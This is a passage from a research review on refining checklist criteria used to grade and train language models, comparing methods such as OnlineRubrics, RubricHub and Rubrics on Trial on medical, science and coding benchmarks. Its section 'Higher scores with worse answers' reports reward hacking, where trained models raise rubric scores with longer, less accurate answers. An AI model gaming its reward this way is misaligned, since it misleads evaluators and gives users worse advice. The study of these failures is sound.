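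## Training experiments with criteria drawn from compared answers

Refined criteria can also serve as the reward for training a model, which allows a test that SEAL's ranking experiments couldn't provide. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often 16, and a grader model scores each answer by the weighted share of checklist items it satisfies. Training favors answers that score above the group's average. Researchers then give the trained model new questions and assess its answers by other means, such as an exam or a different judge.

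If the refined items rewarded only incidental features of the answers they came from, the model would learn those features and should gain little on the other measures. Breaking ties at random shouldn't help much either, because it pushes the model in no consistent direction. But consistently favoring an irrelevant feature, such as length, could still raise scores on any measure that also rewards it.

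Training can also improve a model for reasons unrelated to the checklist. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models improved substantially even under spurious rewards. The most informative comparisons are therefore between copies of the same model trained on different checklists.

### Refining a checklist with the two best answers

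Zhang and colleagues built a refinement method that concentrates on the best answers, as their theorem suggests. GPT-4.1 first writes yes/no items from the task alone, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A grader uses them to score a set of answers from other models. GPT-4.1 then reads the two top-scoring answers and revises the checklist to separate them. Different answers may score highest on the revised checklist, and the process repeats. Unlike SEAL's meta-judge, GPT-4.1 can rewrite, split or delete items, and its prompt doesn't name a winner.

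The researchers used each version of the checklist to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model. The table shows the results for health, where the model trained on 5,000 medical questions. The win rate is the share of 1,000 other questions on which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. HealthBench is a separate medical test whose checklists physicians wrote.

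| Basis of the checklist | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs of great, diverse answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse pairs came from a pool of 16 leading models. Win rates also rose in finance, from 37.2% to 49.6%, and on one set of general prompts, from 31.3% to 39.7%. In longer runs on health and finance, models trained with the original checklist, or one refined with a single pair, soon peaked and then got worse. The checklist refined with diverse pairs delayed this decline.

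Comparing answers was not enough by itself, since the pair of good answers barely changed the win rate and slightly lowered the HealthBench score. Strong answers may have helped because they contain medical knowledge that GPT-4.1 left out when it wrote items from the task alone. Zhang and colleagues did not have GPT-4.1 read the same strong answers one at a time, so their results don't separate the benefit of comparing them from that of reading them. The refined checklists did more than pass on what a model could learn by imitation, since training directly on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers gave a win rate of 25.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.300, well below the results with four pairs.

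GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both so that disagreements between two models wouldn't obscure the effect of the answers. The win rates therefore measure how well each checklist conveyed GPT-4.1's preferences, not whether those preferences are correct. GPT-4.1 conveyed them poorly when it wrote criteria from the task alone and better after it read strong answers. The people in Shankar's study similarly discovered criteria while grading.

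The HealthBench scores are more independent. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model with a conventional reward model, which learns from preferences between answers instead of using a checklist. This reward model learned GPT-4.1's preferences and raised the win rate to 30.7%, close to the 31.4% from the checklist refined with four pairs of great answers, but the model trained with it scored only 0.303 on HealthBench. Training with the refined checklist therefore seems to have improved the model in ways that go beyond matching GPT-4.1's preferences.

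### Better verdicts or fewer ties

Zhang and colleagues also tested how often each checklist agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. For pairs of strong answers, written by Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 40.3% with the original checklist to 49.2% after refinement with four pairs of great answers and 47.9% after refinement with four diverse pairs. For weaker answers, it rose from 66.2% to between 68.9% and 69.8%.

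These figures count every tie as an error, so they combine how often a checklist picks a winner with how often its pick is right. For example, if the original checklist tied 35% of the strong pairs and ranked 62% of the others correctly, it would score 40.3%. If refinement cut the ties to 21% and the checklist still ranked 62% of the others correctly, its score would rise to 49% only because it tied less often. Choosing at random for every pair would score about 50%, slightly more than any of the checklists. The tie rates would show whether refinement made the verdicts more accurate or only reduced ties, but Zhang and colleagues don't report them.

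The training results are better evidence that the new verdicts were often right, because refined items that only broke ties at random should not have raised both the win rate and the HealthBench score.

### The item about urgent imaging

In one example from the same paper, the task is to give the likely diagnosis for a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro name cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot in the veins behind the eyes, and each scores 18 out of 20 on the original checklist. GPT-4.1 then adds an item requiring the answer to mention that urgent imaging, such as a CT or MRI scan, is needed to confirm the diagnosis. Only the first answer mentions this, and it scores 25 out of 27 while the second scores 22. The imaging item accounts for two points of the difference, and the third comes from another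 new item on whether the answer notes that other nerves may be affected.

The imaging item is medically sensible, and a doctor might well prefer the first answer because of it. But the question asks only for the likely diagnosis, so SEAL's ban on requirements beyond the task might exclude the item, even though Zhang and colleagues present it as an exemplary refinement. An answer that gave only the correct diagnosis would score 6 out of 27.

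The result also depends on accurate marking. The first answer gets three points for connecting the girl's eye pain and use of decongestants with a sinus infection, but the printed version doesn't make that connection. It also gets the point for the other nerves without mentioning them. Without these four points it would score 21 and lose. The printed answers look condensed, so the full versions may deserve the marks. Still, the example shows that one generous mark on an old item can outweigh a good new item.

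### Criteria from pairs and from single answers

OnlineRubrics, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, tests the comparison step more directly. It starts with human-written checklists. At each training step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer in each pair comes from the current model, and the other comes from either the original model or the version from the previous step. A further call merges overlapping items, leaving about eight new ones. GPT-4.1-mini then grades the answers on the old and new items together.

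The table compares the resulting models, all based on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. AlpacaEval's win rate compares a model with a reference model, and the length-controlled version adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science exam with an answer key, and the models tested on it were trained on expert science and mathematics questions.

| Checklist used in training | AlpacaEval | Length-controlled | GPQA-Diamond |
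|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| Human-written items | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
| Plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% | 36.6% |
| Plus items from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| Plus items from pairs (original model) | 54.0% | 31.5% | 37.6% |
| Plus items from pairs (previous step) | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% |

(The paper's text credits a single variant with both 55.0% and 31.5%, but its table assigns them to different ones.)

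Criteria drawn from pairs of answers gave a raw AlpacaEval win rate of 55.0%, against 48.1% for criteria drawn from single answers. Controlling for length shrinks this advantage to between 1.0 and 2.1 points. Human-written items had raised the raw win rate by 16.4 points without improving the length-controlled rate. Longer answers therefore probably account for much of the apparent progress in this experiment. On the length-controlled measure, one of the two paired methods also did barely better than a fixed list of general requirements, which needs no comparison of answers.

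GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question exam, is harder to influence with length or style. Criteria from pairs of answers raised the score by 1.4 to 1.9 points compared with human-written items alone. The larger gain amounts to fewer than four more correct answers. Training with criteria from single answers left the model slightly worse than no further training. These results favor drawing criteria from compared answers, but repeated training runs are needed to show that such small differences are reliable.

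Another test used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, so the judge and the writer of the criteria came from different companies. On general prompts, the two models trained with paired criteria beat the original model 67.6% and 68.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for single-answer criteria. On expert questions, the paired methods won 56.5% and 61.0% of the time, and the single-answer method won 57.1%.

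The methods also used different answers. The single-answer method drew its criteria from the original model's answers, while the paired methods included answers from the model in training. The paired methods could therefore detect habits that appeared only during training, such as switching languages halfway through an answer. A fairer comparison would give both types of method the same answers and vary only whether o3-mini received them separately or in pairs.

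Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the need for new items with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The existing checklist gives full marks to any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, and two answers both do. One also includes the claim that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The researchers present this addition as a desirable quality that the checklist misses, but the claim is false because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. An item rewarding it would separate the two answers, but it would also teach the model the false claim.

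### Higher scores with worse answers

Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to raise its reward without getting better at what the reward should measure. When the reward comes from a checklist, this can happen either because the grader credits answers that don't satisfy an item or because the checklist omits something important.

Mahmoud and colleagues separate the two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with checklists for medical and science questions, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the marks. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly credited medical items that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, treated implied statements as explicit, or credited content that was related to the requirement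 but didn't meet it. Splitting compound items would address the first of these mistakes.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check. Every 20 training steps, the training grader and a stronger model from another family mark the same answers. This can reveal the grader's mistakes but not gaps in the checklist, because both models apply the same criteria.

To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare answers from before and after training, with and without the checklist. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklist, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows how the panel's ratings without a checklist changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

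| Quality | Medical test questions | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Answers to the medical test questions grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. About 90% of the weight in the medical checklists was on items that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, while 8.6% was on items that check for errors or unwanted content. After training, the model satisfied more of the items that reward inclusion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those that check for problems. Its answers tended to contain more false claims as it satisfied more inclusion items, but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many it satisfied. The main problem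 therefore seems to be that longer answers offer more opportunities for error.

During the same training, the model's official HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, while the panel's overall rating of its answers to HealthBench questions fell. A higher HealthBench score therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer. In the medical evidence for refinement, the gain that Zhang and colleagues found, from 0.300 to 0.351, might also partly reflect more complete but less accurate or less concise answers. It is hard to tell because they don't report factual correctness or conciseness separately.

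However, the panel was told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but a different prompt might have produced a smaller decline. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once, and they stress that their evidence about inclusion items is correlational.

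### Turning a failure into something to include

A meta-judge can easily turn an omission into a positive requirement. If an answer doesn't mention imaging, the new item can require it. A false or irrelevant statement is harder to convert. Suppose an answer wrongly claims that only carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. The item "States that sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky" would penalize this answer, but also a short, correct answer that doesn't discuss other gases. "Makes no false claims about which gases turn limewater milky" would penalize only the error.

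Several methods' prompts encourage positive items. *QUBRIC* (2026) compares a stronger model's answer with one from the model in training and turns flaws in the weaker answer into criteria that describe correct behavior. OnlineRubrics has o3-mini look for signs of reward hacking but lets it assign only positive weights. In the health checklists of Zhang and colleagues, the most common type of refinement, at 16.7%, was to require an explicit statement, justification or declaration. Penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6%, and comparisons of the weaker answers produced more of them.

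Positively worded items don't have to reward longer answers. One item from OnlineRubrics gives credit to a response that "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration." For the coding task any_int, the item "returns False if any of the three arguments is a float" is also positively worded, and a program can't satisfy it just by adding something correct next to something wrong. SEAL's rule that items describe what a good answer does is therefore less risky for code than for medical advice. On open-ended questions, a meta-judge needs some items on the accuracy and relevance of the whole answer.

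Adding these items may not be enough if they carry little weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical item by satisfying several easy ones. Each new minor requirement also reduces the critical items' share of the score, unless the meta-judge adjusts the weights.

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one model with only positive items and another with penalties as well. The positive-only model scored higher on HealthBench, 66.2 against 63.2 on a 100-point scale. They attribute the difference to graders' poor accuracy on negative items, which fits Han and Kim's finding that judges disagree more about negated requirements. But HealthBench gives most of its weight to what an answer should include, so it may understate the benefit of penalizing errors.

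### Isolating the refinement step

RubricHub is a collection of checklists for about 110,000 prompts. Li and colleagues produced the checklists in stages and trained Qwen3-14B-Base after adding each stage, which gives an estimate of how much refinement contributes. LLMEval-Med is a second medical benchmark.

| Stages included | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes the checklist | 60.9 | 71.7 |
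| Plus writing principles and a sample answer | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Plus items from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Plus items from comparing two strong answers | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The comparison added 1.2 points on HealthBench, less than the 2.9 from the writing principles and sample answer. It appeared to add 3.9 points on LLMEval-Med, but another part of the paper gives a score of 75.3 for what seems to be the same final checklist. If that score is right, refinement didn't improve the LLMEval-Med result. The final stage also made the checklists longer, and Li and colleagues don't compare it with adding the same number of items from another source.

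Mahmoud and colleagues used RubricHub's checklists in their study of reward hacking, so the reward included criteria drawn from comparisons of strong answers. Under this reward, the model's answers became longer and less accurate. We can't tell whether those criteria made the problem better or worse without a run that leaves them out.

*RARE* (2026) tests a single revision more cleanly. It trained a model to write video scripts and, at the first accepted revision of the checklist, split the training into two branches. Both started from the same version of the model, one with the old checklist and the other with the new. The new checklist's advantage grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20. Because everything else started out the same, the revision is the most likely cause, though 20 steps are too few to show whether reward hacking would follow.

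Updating a checklist can also keep its items useful as the model improves. In *DRACO* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long tasks, models trained with fixed checklists reached scores in the mid-90s within about 25 steps, leaving little to distinguish their attempts. DRACO instead writes new items and keeps only those that at least one attempt in the group will probably fail. Its average score was lower by design, but its attempts still scored 91.3% when the researchers graded them on the fixed checklists, which it had never trained on. Training on the new items had therefore covered nearly everything in the old ones, but this doesn't show that the extra distinctions were valid.

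Two other studies found longer-lasting benefits from updating checklists. Piao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher*, trained research agents with and without changing checklists. The version with fixed checklists leveled off on three benchmarks, while the full system kept improving. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) kept the model unchanged and improved its harness, the software that directs the model's work. Performance on new tasks fell increasingly behind performance on the tasks used for improvement when the checklist was fixed, but the gap stayed smaller when the checklist changed.

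### From training to a fixed pool of answers

When an evaluator ranks eight existing answers, the answers can't change in response to the checklist, so they can't become longer or add warnings to earn more points. But some may already be longer than others, and a checklist full of things to include will favor the longer ones. The evaluator would then reward the same qualities that reward hacking produces, even though no model had tried to exploit the checklist.

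An item that is useful for training isn't necessarily useful for ranking. The imaging item can teach a weak model to recommend a scan, but it can't separate eight answers that all recommend one. An item about a bug that appears in only one candidate could correct a ranking but do little for training.

Mistakes also matter less in training than in a single knockout match. If an item favors the better answer 60% of the time, training on thousands of such items can still improve a model, because the correct preferences outnumber the wrong ones. In a single knockout match, the same item produces the wrong winner 40% of the time. A ranking over many tasks also benefits from averaging, but only if the errors don't consistently favor the same models.

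The training methods probably produce more reliable criteria than SEAL does. OnlineRubrics compares eight pairs of answers before adding new items, and it allows o3-mini to add none. Zhang and colleagues let GPT-4.1 correct or delete old items, and their best results came from several pairs of strong answers by different models. SEAL draws each item from one match and has no way to remove it. An evaluator could adopt these practices without training a model, then compare the lengths of the winning answers before and after refinement. If the refined checklist mostly promoted longer answers, a blind comparison by experts who hadn't seen the checklist would show whether those answers were better.

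## Tests of refined criteria on answers they were not drawn from

A criterion overfitted to the answers it was drawn from may do no better than chance at telling better answers from worse ones in a new set for the same task. The most direct test for this is to write criteria from one set of answers and use them to grade another set whose quality is known. Nobody has published such a test of SEAL's items, but several studies have run this test or a similar one on related methods.

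### Grading new answers

In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared methods of writing checklists on nine sets of paired answers for which the better answer was already known. None of the methods used those answers to write the checklists. One method, the refinement procedure of Zhang and colleagues, compares strong answers and revises the checklist to distinguish between them. It used other answers to the same questions, so its checklist items were tested only on new answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged which items each answer satisfied, and the answer that satisfied more was counted as better.

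The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly on some of the sets. The last column shows results for Yang and colleagues' proposed method, which tests each item before keeping it.

| Test set | Checklist from the task alone | Refined on strong answers | Rubrics on Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 62.1 | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 75.6 | 82.2 | 85.6 |
| JudgeBench, coding | 67.1 | 69.9 | 68.5 |
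| RM-Bench, code | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 63.0 | 63.1 | 68.0 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 73.3 | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| Average of all nine | 71.1 | 76.0 | 79.2 |

Ties earned half credit, so breaking them at random would not have raised the expected score. The refined checklists' five-point advantage therefore came from more accurate verdicts. Zhang and colleagues could not show this with their own figures because they counted every tie as an error.

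The advantage is very uneven, though, and is largest on reasoning questions, many of which have a single right answer. In one of the paper's examples, which asks which of four numbers is prime, the first checklist item is "Selects (C) 29." Comparing several answers may help a model work out the solution, and the checklist then serves as an answer key. This is valuable, but different from noticing a subtle fault that separates two correct programs. Refinement added about three points on the coding sets and nothing on chat. Shen and colleagues' method, which also derives criteria from sample answers, averaged only 71.6.

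Refined checklists also help better graders less. On JudgeBench, the final method beat the task-only checklists by 11.5 points when GPT-4.1-mini marked the items, but by 3.1 points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did. A capable judge probably detects more without specific guidance, so the benefit for GPT-5.5 in SEAL could be even smaller.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating items written from observed failures. GPT-5.1 drafts five checklists, and the method keeps the best one and fills its gaps from the other drafts and the task text. GPT-5.1 then writes deliberately poor answers whose defects the checklist might miss. A separate reviewer sees only the task and one of these answers, and lists the answer's defects. Another model call turns any defects missing from the checklist into new items. A similar step looks for omissions in an answer written to satisfy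 the whole checklist. Finally, the method removes items that look misleading.

Eight other models, some newer than GPT-5.1, each answered every task once. The researchers ranked these answers with the generated checklist and with one written by experts, then averaged the correlations between the two rankings across four benchmarks.

| Checklist after | Average number of items | Rank agreement with experts |
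|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Filling gaps | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Adding items from poor answers | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Adding items from omissions | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Pruning | 26.7 | 0.408 |

Adding four items to fill gaps in the checklist did not improve agreement, but adding four more based on defects in actual answers raised it by 0.026, so the checklist's greater length alone probably doesn't explain the gain. This is good evidence that failures in one set of answers can yield checks that work on another, although the failures were artificial and the gain was small.

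A second round of additions and pruning raised agreement to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. These values are lower than SEAL's, but they measure a harder task. Each is an average over rankings of eight single answers, whereas SEAL's figures compare rankings of models over a hundred or more tasks, where much of the noise cancels. SEAL's reference also came from its own judge. On a set of human preferences, Rubricon's accuracy was 59.8% and the next-best method's was 59.3%, with standard errors of almost two points, so neither is clearly better. Rubricon also had some expert help on two of the four benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 received experts' reasoning or sample answers, though never their checklists.

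### Filtering by model strength

Tkachenko and colleagues choose drafts and prune items partly by a number they call the strong–weak edge, adapted from Shen and colleagues' filter:

edge = share of passes among the stronger model's answers − share among the weaker model's

For each task, the method takes five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and a grader checks each answer against each checklist item three times. An item's edge is its pass rate on GPT-5.1's answers minus its pass rate on Llama's. If an item passes in 12 of the 15 checks on GPT-5.1's answers and 3 of the 9 on Llama's, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = +0.47. If it passes in 6 of 15 and 5 of 9, its edge is −0.16, and the method would drop it because it drops any item below −0.10.

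With so few answers, the edge is a rough filter. Suppose an item describes an irrelevant feature that appears in half of all answers, whichever model wrote them, and the three checks of an answer always agree. The item then falls below −0.10 only 38% of the time, so most such items survive. The filter does treat good items more gently. One that 80% of the stronger model's answers satisfy, and 40% of the weaker model's, would fall below the line about 6% of the time. (The method also prunes items that a language model thinks a weak or evasive answer could satisfy, which may catch more.)

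A deeper problem is that using the edge requires assuming which model is stronger, which is often what an evaluation is meant to discover. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 outscored the larger Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval. An evaluator who assumed that the larger model was stronger and dropped the items on which Sonnet did better would discard evidence that Sonnet was stronger, and the refined ranking would partly reflect the evaluator's assumption.

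Tkachenko and colleagues reduce this risk by using two models of very different ability and leaving both out of the test. They acknowledge that a weaker model may still write the better answer to a given task. But an item can get a higher edge by favoring any habit that GPT-5.1 has and Llama lacks, such as a preferred layout, and two of the eight tested models are versions of GPT-5.2 that may share GPT-5.1's habits. The edge also provides little evidence of how well an item compares answers of similar quality. If Llama fails an item every time and GPT-5.1 passes it sometimes, the edge is positive even when the item favors the worse of two GPT-5.1 answers.

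### Putting each item on trial

Yang and colleagues do not need a strength order, because they test each proposed item on newly written answers. A model writes an answer that satisfies the item, then edits it as little as possible so that it no longer satisfies the item. If a judge who sees only the task and the two answers prefers the original, the item passes the first test.

This test alone is too easy to pass, because removing whatever satisfies an item often damages the answer. In the prime-number example, the proposed item requires checking the options in at least two separate reasoning steps. Deleting those steps leaves a bare "Answer: (C)", which is worse because it gives no justification. So the model also writes the best answer it can that violates the item from the start. This answer points out in a single step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting that step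 in two doesn't improve the answer, so the judge declares a tie and the method rejects the item. The method keeps an item only if satisfying it improves the answer in both tests.

The alternative answers help. Average accuracy on the nine sets was 79.2% with both tests, 77.3% with only the alternative answers, and 76.1% with only the first pair.

Another experiment suggests why reading an item may not be enough to judge it. Gemini 3.1 Pro added one plausible but harmful criterion to each of 600 checklists, 200 from each of three benchmarks. Two models then had to identify the better checklist, either by reading both versions or by comparing answers written to satisfy them. The models scored between 0.65 and 0.91 when they compared answers. When they read the checklists, they scored between 0.15 and 0.72, and did worse than guessing (0.5) in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark.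 Perhaps they took the longer checklist for the more thorough one. SEAL's meta-judge also has no answers written to test a new item, so it may have the same weakness.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether superficial style would sway judgments made with their checklists. RM-Bench contains each answer in a concise version, a longer plain version, and a longer version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. They paired the concise version of the better answer with a longer version of the worse one, either plain or formatted. The filter reduced the influence of style but did not remove it. Accuracy generally fell, most sharply on chat and safety questions, but in every domain their checklists remained more accurate than both the task-only ones and those built without alternative answers.

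Training with these checklists may improve completeness more than accuracy. Three small models trained with them gained 3.3 to 5.4 points out of 100 on the completeness items of a hard set of medical questions, but only 0.3 to 1.4 points on the accuracy items. Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs showed a similar imbalance.

The method also depends on a judge that can recognize the better answer. In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed the items, wrote the answers and compared them, so a weakness in that model could affect all three steps. Yang and colleagues say the judge is likely to have trouble with complex code, and they suggest running the programs. The method takes a lot of computation too, since each question can go through up to ten rounds of proposals.

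### Whether satisfying an item improves the answer

In *Rubrics on Trial*, a language model decides whether an edit made an answer better. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, use experts' criteria as the measure instead. They took GPT-5.6-Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench questions and had the same model edit each answer, as little as possible, to satisfy every item on a generated checklist. They then calculated

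transfer = (expert criteria met after the edit − expert criteria met before) / expert criteria unmet before

If an answer missed ten expert criteria and the edit gained a net two, transfer would be 20%. Transfer was 11% for checklists from Claude Opus 5 and not significantly above zero for those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The effect was much larger in the other direction. When the model edited answers to fail every generated item, the answers lost 55–70% of the expert criteria they had met.

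Some of that asymmetry comes from changes in length. The edits that made answers fail cut them to 42% of their original length on average, which would remove much of what experts value regardless of what was on the checklist. The edits that made answers pass lengthened them by 46%, mostly with little or no gain.

The researchers also edited answers for one item at a time, which changes the length much less. Of the generated items that the answer initially failed, 82–87% were irrelevant by their measure, meaning that satisfying the item did not lead the answer to meet any additional expert criterion, compared with 47–57% of the items it initially passed. This is discouraging for checklist refinement, since the aim is to find items that a strong answer fails. However, the generated checklists came from the questions alone, and a meta-judge that had compared answers might choose better items.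 Physicians' checklists also have gaps, so an item that affects none of their criteria may still describe a real fault.

These results also show the limits of rank agreement. The checklists from all three generators, including Qwen's, whose items brought no measurable gain, correlated moderately with the experts' checklists across answers from eight models. Two checklists can rank answers similarly because stronger models tend to do better on both, even if none of their items match.

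The method would suit SEAL well, especially on code, where tests could replace expert criteria. An evaluator could edit the losing function to satisfy the new checklist item, then run both versions. On any_int, replacing a correct type comparison with isinstance would not fix anything the task specifies, but adding the missing argument checks would correct a wrong result.

### When the checklist changes with the answer

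In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) go further than SEAL by training a model to write a separate checklist for every answer. They trained it on checklists that GPT-5 had tailored to individual question–answer pairs. Two experienced raters then compared the model's checklists with a fixed list of nine general qualities on 240 question–answer pairs. On a five-point scale, the model's checklists scored higher for relevance (3.97 against 3.33) and slightly higher for coverage of likely faults (4.24 against 4.03).

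To measure how much a checklist depends on the answer, Du and colleagues took 180 questions with several answers each and compared the words in the item names:

change = 1 − (words in both checklists / words in either)

Checklists for two different answers differed by 0.37 on average. If each checklist used 20 different words in its names, they would share 15 or 16. Two checklists written separately from the question alone differed by 0.09, which gives some idea of random variation.

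Du and colleagues treat the higher figure as a desirable sensitivity to the answer. They are right when the checklist is used for feedback, because an answer with an arithmetic slip needs different advice from one with a missing step. But if the first answer's checklist concentrates on arithmetic and the second's on missing steps, their scores will not be comparable, because each answer will do badly on its own checklist and well on the other's.

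Marking both answers with both checklists would help to tell adaptation from inconsistency. If the same answer scores higher on both, the checklists only describe its advantage differently. If a different answer wins on each, the choice of checklist decides the winner, and an evaluator should combine the checklists before judging. Du and colleagues did not run this test. They also did not generate a checklist twice for the same answer, so some of the 0.37 may be random variation that increases when the model reads an answer. The measure covers only names, so it counts a reworded name as a change but misses a changed requirement under the same name.

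SEAL avoids the most serious form of this problem by applying the same checklist to both answers in a match. But the checklist can change between matches, so margins from a quarter-final and a semi-final may not be comparable, even though SEAL adds them together to rank the losers.

### Lessons drawn from many cases

A criterion that has to explain many answers is less likely to fit the quirks of a single one. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) apply this principle in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, learning one checklist for a whole type of task from reviewers' comments on drafts. A language model infers a first version from the comments, then uses it to predict what a reviewer would write about a given passage. Another model call compares the predictions with the real comments, and a third revises the checklist to correct the mismatches.

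The researchers used 60% of the drafts for learning and 20% for choosing the best checklist from ten rounds, and saved the rest for the final test. On these unseen drafts, predictions scored an average of 2.90 out of 10 without a checklist, 4.66 with the first version and 4.93 with the refined one. Most of the benefit came from having a checklist, but refinement added to it. Scores on the learning and selection drafts rose together, with no clear sign of overfitting.

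For six of the nine tasks, the researchers could also compare the learned checklists with reference checklists. A language model scored the learned checklists out of 10 for recall (covering the important reference criteria) and precision (avoiding excessive or inappropriate criteria).

| Change after refinement | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Health | +3.80 | −0.16 |
| Materials | +1.86 | −0.20 |
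| Chemistry | +0.84 | +1.04 |
| Biology | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Cybersecurity | +0.08 | −1.06 |
| Education | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Average | +1.17 | −0.19 |

Refinement usually found more of the criteria that mattered, while adding slightly more unwanted ones on average. In cybersecurity and education, however, it added almost only unwanted criteria, so even a method that learns from many drafts and is checked on others can make a checklist worse. The evidence is also limited because only two of the nine tasks used comments written by people. The other seven used synthetic comments based on the reference criteria, and these comments are probably easier to turn back into a checklist.

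*Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) separates general lessons from specific checks. Its method, Learning While Evaluating, keeps a set of instructions that grows as the judge works through a benchmark. For each new pair of answers, the judge uses these instructions to write specific criteria, gives its verdict and reviews its own work. It adds to the instructions only advice that might help with later cases, such as weighing how much an exaggeration or omission matters. It updates them after every four cases rather than after each one, "to prevent overfitting to individual samples". SEAL, by contrast, keeps specific checks for the rest of one task and apparently carries nothing over to the next.

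A version that uses less compute first judges each pair of answers in both orders and applies the method only when the verdict changes with the order. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on two benchmarks of answers to questions about images. A pair counts as correct only if the judge chooses the better answer in both orders.

| Method | VLRewardBench, correct | VLRewardBench, same verdict in both orders | MMRewardBench, correct |
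|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 52.9% | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| Specific criteria only | 52.9% | 72.7% | 74.2% |
| Plus lessons from every case | 64.6% | 80.5% | 72.7% |
| Plus lessons from flipped cases | 64.8% | 94.0% | 80.8% |

Specific criteria alone brought no improvement and made the judge less consistent on VLRewardBench. Adding general lessons helped a great deal there, but on MMRewardBench it helped only when the judge focused on cases where its verdict had flipped. The 94% figure partly reflects the design, because this version leaves every consistent verdict unchanged. Those verdicts can still be wrong, and Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find these errors. A meta-judge that acts only after close matches would similarly miss cases where the judge is confidently wrong.

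### Safeguards for a fixed pool

These designs suggest three ways to protect a ranking of existing answers from overfitted checklist items. Researchers have tried parts of them, but no published work combines them in a tournament like SEAL's.

The most important step is to derive items from some answers and apply them to others. With eight candidates, an evaluator could form four groups of two. For a match between candidates from different groups, the meta-judge would write items using only the other two groups, which requires at most six checklists per task. Neither contestant's answer would then shape the items that decide its match, which would also remove the earlier-winner advantage. The drawback is that an error made by only one candidate would never produce an item for judging that candidate, and such errors may be what separates strong models. A simpler alternative is to write items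 from answers outside the pool, as Tkachenko and colleagues did. Their results, and the test of Zhang and colleagues' method on unseen answers, are the best evidence that items can still work on answers they were not drawn from.

Another safeguard is to judge earlier matches again with the final checklist. For SEAL, this would add seven calls per task, for a total of about 19, compared with 28 for exhaustive judging. If a quarter-final verdict changed, the evaluator would have to replay the matches that followed or treat the final ranking as doubtful. Rejudging would apply the same checklist to every match, but an item drawn from a winner's answer would still favor that answer. Yoshida and colleagues similarly repeat their predictions after each revision, but nobody seems to have published the share of tournament verdicts that change on rejudging.

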